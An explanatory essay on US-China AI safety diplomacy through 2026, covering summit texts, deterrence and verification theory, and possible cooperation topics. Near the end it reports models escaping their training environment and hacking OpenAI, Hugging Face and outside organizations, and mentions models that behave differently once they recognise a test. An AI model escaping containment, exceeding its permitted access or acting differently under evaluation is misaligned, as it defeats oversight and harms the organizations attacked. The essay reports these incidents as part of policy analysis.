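# Could US-China Cooperation on Common AI Safety Standards Be Made Credible, and What Would It Require?

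## What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and since 2024 their governments have held occasional official talks about the dangers. Many of these dangers cross borders. A model that helps criminals break into hospital networks, or helps someone design a pathogen, threatens both countries wherever it was trained. But each government sees AI as a race, and each has reason to fear that safety rules would slow its own companies while its rival's carried on. To cooperate on common safety standards, Washington and Beijing would have to hold their developers to the same written requirements, and each would need good grounds to believe the other was doing so. The public record falls well short of that, with only a few meetings, two parallel summit texts and some remarks by American officials in television interviews.

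The American industry centres on a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train *frontier models*, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and mostly sell access to them while keeping the models private. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They have released many of their best systems as *open-weight models*, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can then run or change the model, and nobody can recall it, so a safety rule for such a model has to apply before release.

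Both countries' AI industries depend on *compute*, the processing that AI chips do to train or run a model, which engineers count in operations. The United States has the advantage in compute. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Apple had committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for the year. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, can sell to Chinese buyers only what the US government licenses, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. Developers and governments run *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, to find out whether it is dangerous.

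### Dialogues, alert lines, standards and treaties

News reports use "deal", "pact" and "agreement" for very different arrangements. Suppose both governments worry about a model that can break into power grids. In a *dialogue*, officials are obliged only to meet, where they tell each other what they fear and perhaps what they are doing about it. A *confidence-building measure* is a modest step that lowers the risk that the two sides misread each other, without limiting capability. The usual example is an alert line, which Beijing could use to tell Washington that an intrusion came from a Chinese company's runaway model and not from the Chinese army.

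A *common standard* is much more demanding. It is a written safety requirement that both countries apply to their own AI developers, and it specifies a test and the consequence of failing it. In the power-grid case, it might require every developer to run a specific hacking evaluation before releasing a model, and to withhold the model if it scores above a set level.

A *binding treaty* is a legal form that can contain any of these things or none. It creates obligations under international law, and in the United States it normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Two governments could adopt the same testing rule through their domestic regulators without a treaty. A treaty does not necessarily provide for *verification*, which means gathering evidence on whether the other side is keeping its promise. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, binds its members but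 gives them no inspection system.

Unofficial meetings add to the confusion about what the governments have agreed. Shortly before the Washington summit, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of "Track Two" dialogues, run by think tanks and universities, where American and Chinese experts discuss the shared risks of AI. These meetings can produce ideas that officials later adopt, but the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

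### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a senior Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. In separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office.

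Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official summaries, so it remains one of the firmest points they have agreed on. But it covers only one decision, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. Both sides also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

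The two countries' leaders discussed AI again when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) places AI within the visit's slogan, "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which Chinese officials have attached to the AI talks ever since. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The Next Web took the remarks as a procedural signal more than a policy announcement, which seems right, since Trump confirmed that AI was on the agenda but described no rule.

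The summit restarted official talks. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' view that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This reason to talk doesn't require Washington to trust China. But the argument is public, so it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to disclose little.

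Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, discussed AI on 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider trade consultations candid, in-depth and constructive. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two sides' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

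In 2024, diplomats and security officials handled AI talks between the two governments. In 2026, the negotiators who also bargain over tariffs and rare earths did. Unlike the Geneva delegations, these negotiators have regular meetings and direct access to both leaders. But a dispute over soybeans or chips could now halt the AI talks too.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi's visit lasted from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. Late that Friday night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council issued its own text on Saturday. The AI passages in the two texts, both quoted in the ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely match.

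| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" them |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
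| Alert line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. That gives them more weight than a leader's informal remarks. But they promise only an exchange of views and a channel, which amount to a dialogue and a confidence-building measure, and neither passage obliges AI developers to do anything.

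The most visible difference is the name of the technology. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the State Council still wrote "AI" the next day. The mismatch is harmless in a dialogue but would matter more in a standard, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability. A rule for "SI" could therefore cover every chatbot or almost nothing, depending on which meaning was applied, so the drafters would have to specify which models it covers.

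The incident channel drew comparisons with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on the channel in the weekend talks before the summit, and that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to a one-page Chinese statement cited in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That Associated Press report said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but it included a more hopeful reading from Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. Wang saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

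Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, and that it is willing to continue exchanges with the United States alongside this (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). He was answering a reporter who asked whether the bilateral talks would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. At Geneva, China had already taken the same position on the UN.

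### The session due in November

On 8 October, two weeks after the Washington summit, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning gave no date and suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The Foreign Ministry had itself led the Chinese side at the earlier talks in Geneva.

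In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the talks might cover. In the prepared text, which *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes, he warns against illusions about the two countries' differences and presents the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He then went beyond the September texts, saying that the American side expected the two countries to share "best practices" on how they test advanced models before release and on how people can stay in charge of the technology.

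This is the closest either government has come in public to discussing common standards. If American and Chinese testers explained to each other how they measure a model's hacking ability, for example, they would have some of what they need to build a shared test. But Bessent described only what he expected to happen, and best practices aren't binding, so either side could keep testing as before or not test at all.

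It is unclear whether the session took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as upcoming on 17 November, and no public report up to 5 December appears to record a separate meeting of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange. The first deadline the two governments set themselves on AI has passed, and neither has publicly shown that it was met.

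### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the mood was warm, with a brief hug at the foot of the aircraft stairs, but that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting. The meeting seems to have produced no joint text on AI, and the three separate accounts that came out of it do not match.

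Trump told the American network NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI, that both had a strong interest in it, and that they thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails. Headlines presented this as an agreement, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), whose text also records Trump's admission that the two had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The phrase therefore rests on one leader's description of a private conversation. Because neither man defined the guardrails, developers cannot know what they require, and neither government could accuse the other of breaking them.

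The Chinese account came from the state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, which Xiong (2026) edited for Guangming Online. It says Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The term "super intelligence" appears once, in a list of areas where Trump wanted more cooperation. The report does not mention guardrails or military uses of AI. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" but does not say whether the plan will deal with AI.

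Bessent gave the third account to the business channel CNBC on 20 November, after returning from the trip. He said one of its main achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require a person to take part in every choice of target, while the second would let software run a campaign once a general had approved its start. The word "involved" is also vague, and could cover an officer who approves a thousand machine-picked targets in an afternoon.

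The Chinese readout does not contradict Bessent, since governments choose what to put in such summaries and "always remains under human control" could be Beijing's general wording for the same exchange. But the 2024 sentence from Lima covered only nuclear weapons and was published by both governments, whereas the 2026 version would cover far more military activity and its only source is one American official. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. An American negotiator would be unwise to treat the promise as a Chinese commitment until Beijing repeats it in its own words.

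### What the two leaders say they want

Berkowitz recalled in September that Trump has often said the main thing in AI is to beat China. That month Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to hand China the advantage, and after meeting Xi he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he declared that he opposed strong regulation meant to control and suppress SI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. He also spoke in favor of minimum guardrails that day. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are few and do not slow American companies, but Trump has not said which guardrails would meet those conditions.

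In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and in Shenzhen he asked for coordination as well as communication. His officials attach conditions about who else takes part. When a reporter asked Mao Ning on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Mao answered that nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported.

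China is also deeply suspicious of American safety warnings. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stricter regulation and cooperation with China, but added that China must not become the dominant AI power. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that China's leadership and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Trump and the Chinese leadership had thus each accused advocates of restraint of working for the other side, although the rhetoric had since cooled, according to the same article.

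These positions leave a little room for agreement. Trump objects to strong rules but accepts minimal ones in principle. Xi wants coordination but has not said publicly what it should consist of. A first common standard would probably have to be limited enough for Trump to call it a minimum, and open enough to other countries for Beijing to reconcile it with its support for the UN.

### The G20 meeting in Miami

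The next chance to close any of these gaps is the Group of 20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian report of 5 December. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that the United States had removed much of the substance from the summit's own agenda and presented the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

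Trade looks likely to take up most of the Miami meeting. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two sides have yet to complete proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. AsiaOne expected the meeting to address both matters. Neither government seems to have announced a text on AI for the meeting.

### What exists on paper

The written record on AI itself consists of the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, the parallel passages of September 2026 and Xinhua's line about human control. In the September passages, the two governments create a dialogue and promise an incident channel. Neither government has said publicly who would staff that channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The minimum guardrails and the rule on military decisions have so far appeared only in interviews with Trump and Bessent.

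As far as public texts show, the two governments have not agreed on a common AI safety standard. They have not specified an evaluation that a frontier model must pass, a level of capability or compute at which a developer's duties begin, or a penalty for ignoring those duties. They have not agreed on verification either, and no public text gives officials of either country the right to inspect the other's laboratories, count its chips or see its test results.

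## How to test whether a promise between rivals is credible

If Washington and Beijing made the hacking test from the power-grid example mandatory for all their AI developers, each government would have to decide whether to believe that the other was enforcing the rule. Official statements would not help it decide, because a government that meant to cheat would say the same things as one that meant to comply. A promise between rivals is a *credible commitment* when each side has a reason to believe it that does not depend on trust. Usually the reason is that breaking the promise would probably be detected, and would then do the violator more harm than good.

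### When cheating does not pay

Let G be what a government gains by breaking its promise unnoticed. Under an AI testing rule, this might be a few months' head start for its companies. Let L be what it loses if the other side catches it, perhaps because the rival drops its own restraint or cuts off trade. Let p be the probability that the other side catches it. If keeping the promise counts as zero, then cheating is worth on average

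(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay when this is less than zero, which means that pL must be greater than (1 − p)G. Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) > G, and so

**p > G / (G + L)**

If G is 10 and L is 30, the threshold is 10/40, so any chance of exposure above 25% deters cheating. If L falls to 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 67%. If L is zero, even a government certain to be caught does no worse by cheating than by complying. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of G to L matters.

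Inspection and punishment can therefore partly replace each other. A modest chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating if the consequences are severe, but mild consequences require very good monitoring. A potential cheater acts on the values it expects, and the L it expects may be smaller than the text of an agreement suggests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids calling out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If Beijing believed that, it would expect a small L whatever penalties the agreement specified.

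The rule on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen does badly on this test. An outside observer can't tell a strike that an officer approved from one that software chose alone, so p is close to zero and no plausible L is large enough to make up for it.

The available punishment limits how ambitious an agreement can be. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the punishment need not be fair, but it must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped it. They model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country answers cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of ending cooperation forever cannot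 support a cut of more than about 37%.

G depends heavily on what the agreement restricts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)*, a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, concludes that an AI agreement is most stable when defecting first improves a country's chance of winning the race the least. On this measure, a testing rule is much easier to make credible than a pause, because a company that secretly skips one evaluation gains perhaps a few weeks, whereas a government that secretly trains a far stronger model while its rival has paused might gain a great deal more. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the extreme case, in which powerful AI would let one country dominate the rest indefinitely. An aggressive government could then act restrained until it had the capability and break its word, because no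 ordinary penalty would outweigh that dominance.

### Catching a violation in time

A second condition is that the rival must be able to detect a violation and respond before the cheater gains a lasting lead. Otherwise, the prospect of detection won't deter cheating. If a secret training program would put one country permanently ahead in eight months, and its rival would need five months to discover it and four more to catch up, the agreement fails even if discovery is certain.

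The time available to catch cheating can shrink even while both countries comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, at an assumed rate that doubles compute every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more compute.

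A shorter window calls for closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring stops being worth its cost when the window falls below 6.89 months, in the nineteenth month of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of American or Chinese capabilities, so the direction of the effect matters more than the dates. A pause may also be harder to police when the rivals are more equal. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

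Whether testing catches a violation in time depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model the day it is released and run the agreed evaluation themselves. That is soon enough to stop China from gaining a lasting lead by cheating, but too late to keep the model from criminals, since nobody can recall it. A model that a company uses only internally may never reach an outside tester.

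### When inspection blocks agreement

More inspection may help with both conditions, but states often refuse it because it also reveals information a rival could exploit, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. In the paper's model, inspection must be open enough to make cheating too risky (the transparency requirement), but limited enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learns (the security requirement). If reassuring one side takes more openness than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

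Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, rivals could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected side would allow enough inspection to make cheating hopeless. They find this true even if the other side would be slow to respond to cheating, since it would have been just as slow without a deal. A pause in AI development may be a harder case, because a laboratory that has stopped work must restart before it can respond.

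Iraq shows how damaging the trade-off can be. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, yet kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Drawing on captured recordings, Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to the regime's fear for its survival. The United States was trying to organize Saddam's overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The sites inspectors most needed to see included his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

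Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. The naval treaties needed no inspectors, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. But Downs and his colleagues cite evidence that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of these treaties, and that domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about. The two accounts are largely compatible, because spies could detect an extra battleship much more easily than a cruiser 20% over its declared weight. The chance of detection will also vary with the violation in an AI agreement. A secret data center the size of a small town is much easier to find than a falsified test report.

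Political scientists who study dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, look at two properties that affect this trade-off. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see. Civilian and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. But nuclear plants are few and separate from most other activity, so governments have accepted intrusive inspections there. In the 1970s, satellites became widely used, and their civilian and military uses became hard to tell apart. The superpowers then failed three times to agree to ban anti-satellite weapons, and in one round Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to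 cover the American Space Shuttle.

Promises about AI are hard to verify for two reasons. First, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, and even someone standing in the data center may not be able to tell the difference. Second, AI is spreading through both countries' economies and militaries, so an inspector looking for one evaluation result inside a leading laboratory might also see trade secrets, customers' data and defense work.

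These problems are worst for a limit that covers only military AI. In a footnote on the interwar talks, Coe and Vaynman observe that a ban on all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones, would have removed the need to tell tractors from tanks, but would have done great harm to the economy. A common standard for every frontier model would likewise remove the need to tell military models from civilian ones. It would do much less economic harm, because developers would only have to test their models, not give them up. The standard would also have to cover the armed forces' own models, which neither government has publicly offered to include. Inspectors could still learn too much, so the checks would have to reveal very little beyond the result.

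### Costly signals

Governments can also make a promise more believable before any inspection. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty that applies only if the promise is broken, usually punishment by an audience at home. A leader *sinks costs* by immediately giving up something that can't be recovered, whether or not the promise is kept.

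CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI. Its examples of tying hands include a public commitment to test and evaluate models. An American president who announced such a commitment on behalf of the whole industry and then abandoned it would suffer a loss of reputation. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms. Once a government has built a licensing office and its companies have paid to comply, neither can get the money back.

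In the deterrence condition, tying hands raises L directly. Sunk costs change neither G nor L, because the money is gone whether or not the government later cheats. They show only that the government cared enough to pay. Patell and Guest warn that this evidence loses value when the prize is large, because an aggressive government would also pay and bide its time. Leaders also change, and a signal of one president's intentions is weak evidence of the next president's.

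Tying a leader's hands with a promise works only if an audience would notice and object when the leader broke it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the breach seemed to benefit the United States. *The Cost of Empty Threats (2011)* adds that authoritarian governments facing threats from democracies do not see the risk of such punishment, known as audience costs, in the way the theory expects. Beijing might therefore give little weight to a presidential pledge even if the president would suffer for breaking it. Trump has even less at stake with his "minimum guardrails" because they are undefined.

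A refundable deposit may make a promise more convincing. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two types of signal to Fearon's two. *Installment costs* are fixed costs that fall due later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. *Reducible costs* are those a government pays at the start and can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four types improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Two governments might, for example, each place money with a third country and get it back in stages as their developers passed agreed checks. However, officials with intelligence reports and a suspicious legislature may judge signals differently from the participants in Quek's experiments.

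### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, fails most of these conditions. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no provision for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's main sponsors, had a veto.

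Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that made drugs and vaccines. It became the center of a secret weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and the program continued. Western governments learned the program's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

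The deterrence condition failed because both the chance of being caught, p, and the loss if caught, L, were too low. Outsiders could not tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant without going inside, and the veto protected Moscow from any Security Council penalty. If G was 10 and Soviet leaders expected to lose 5 if exposed, they would have had to expect about a 67% chance of being caught to be deterred, and for most of those years the real chance was surely far lower. The timing condition also failed, because detection took about fifteen years and the program needed far less time to produce weapons. Both sides' nuclear arsenals, rather than the convention, probably kept these weapons from giving Moscow a lasting military lead.

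Giving up weapons did not convince the other side either. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed a word of Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their program. The Soviets had no way to confirm that the United States had disarmed.

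In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to repair it with a verification protocol, which would have required countries to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheater and would put biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk. On that view, the draft failed both the transparency requirement and the security requirement. AI shares the features that made biology hard to verify, including dual-use facilities and valuable commercial secrets.

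### Promises that change nothing

The United States had given up biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so complying required no change of policy. The Soviet Union still wanted such weapons, and it cheated. Downs and colleagues argue more generally that governments keep most of their international agreements mainly because they choose agreements that demand little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

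Their evidence includes the best-known nuclear agreements of the 1970s. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood, and the second agreement allowed total warheads to grow by 50% to 70%. When governments wanted deeper cooperation on trade, they also strengthened enforcement by making it much harder for a country to block penalties against itself at the World Trade Organization. If deeper cooperation does require stronger enforcement, a good record on an easy AI standard would give Washington and Beijing very little evidence about whether a demanding one would hold. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is an easy promise of this kind.

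The objection is strong, but a shallow agreement can still help by making a rival's behavior easier to interpret, and Downs and his colleagues do not claim that such agreements are useless. If Chinese developers routinely reported when they had run an agreed evaluation, American officials would know what a normal release looked like and might be slower to treat an unfamiliar one as a military project. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits past treaties, including New START and Open Skies, with making the security environment more predictable. Those treaties included inspections or surveillance flights, however, so they only partly support the case for agreements that have neither. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that institutions can influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. A modest agreement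 might therefore be informative even if it constrained neither side much.

Misreading is a particular danger when leaders change. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarized by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. A shallow AI agreement is therefore worth having if it places little burden on either government, produces information, and doesn't make either government less vigilant.

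### A checklist for any proposed agreement

1. Does the text define a violation clearly enough for both sides to recognize one?
2. For the most tempting violation, how large are G and L, and would the injured side really impose L?
3. Is the chance of detection greater than G/(G + L)?
4. Do detection and response together take less time than the cheater needs to gain a lasting lead, and will that still be true in two years?
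5. Can inspectors learn enough to reassure one side without learning enough to harm the other?
6. What has each government already paid or put at risk, and can the other side confirm it?
7. What would each side have to do that it would not have done anyway? If the answer is nothing, what would the agreement reveal?

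## Choosing which safety problems to work on together

Because some promises are much easier to make credible than others, Washington and Beijing can improve their chances before drafting anything, by starting with a suitable problem. Four criteria help in finding one:

1. **Shared interest.** Both countries would suffer if the problem went unsolved, whichever of them built the model.
2. **Little gain in capability.** The work would not help the rival build stronger models or weapons.
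3. **Little exposure of secrets.** Neither side would have to reveal how its laboratories, networks or weapons work.
4. **A result each side can check.** Neither would have to take the other's word for what the work produced.

Few subjects meet all four. Labels on AI-generated pictures do well on the last three, but they do nothing to reduce the dangers that led the two governments to start talks.

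### Where the two countries share a worry

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared interests in what each country's institutions tell their own people. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The Chinese documents included 13 company papers and 14 party and state documents. Most of the American documents came from the executive branch, and the rest included reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on their own models. They left out international declarations, which governments write partly for foreign audiences.

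They read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy tool each one discussed. Two of them then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often independent readers would have agreed, so the grades are informed judgments.

| Overlap | Risks | Policy tools |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
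| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; fragile or unexplainable models | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; trial schemes; controls on data and compute |

The pattern is discouraging for a security negotiator, because the two countries agreed most on the problems with the lowest stakes. Among dangerous capabilities, they came closest to agreeing on chemical and biological weapons, but they approached even these differently. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned such weapons, but a later draft dropped them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested models on hazardous chemicals as part of "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive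 order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model could pass a test for forbidden text and still help a terrorist with laboratory work.

The comparison is also dated. Much of the American evidence came from that executive order, which Trump has since rescinded. In the Chinese documents, Siddiqui and colleagues found only some concern about models escaping human control, far less than in the American ones. By September 2026 that had changed, at least among Beijing's foreign-policy experts. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed three shared risks: AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Sun wanted the two governments to name responsible departments and hold regular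 discussions between officials and technical experts.

Scientists from both countries had said much the same for years in joint statements collected in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Accidents in the summer of 2026 gave the warnings more force. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts that in July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic's models compromised three outside organizations the same month. Testers later found Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 acting outside the limits of their safety tests, so companies in both countries have first-hand experience of the problem.

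*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports similar proposals from American experts at a Brookings Institution event on 6 October. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on measuring loss-of-control risks, testing models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and building "sandboxes", closed environments that reliably contain a model. Kyle Chan of Brookings preferred to begin with "selective sharing" of limited, even public, information about worrying incidents. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, rejected arms control as a template for now because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. China Daily is state-owned and has an interest in showing that dialogue is possible,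 but it did print Lewis's doubts.

The broadest list of subjects comes from two scientific meetings in Singapore. The first, on 26 April 2025, had more than 100 participants from 11 countries and led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sorted technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, "societal resilience", which means preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop.

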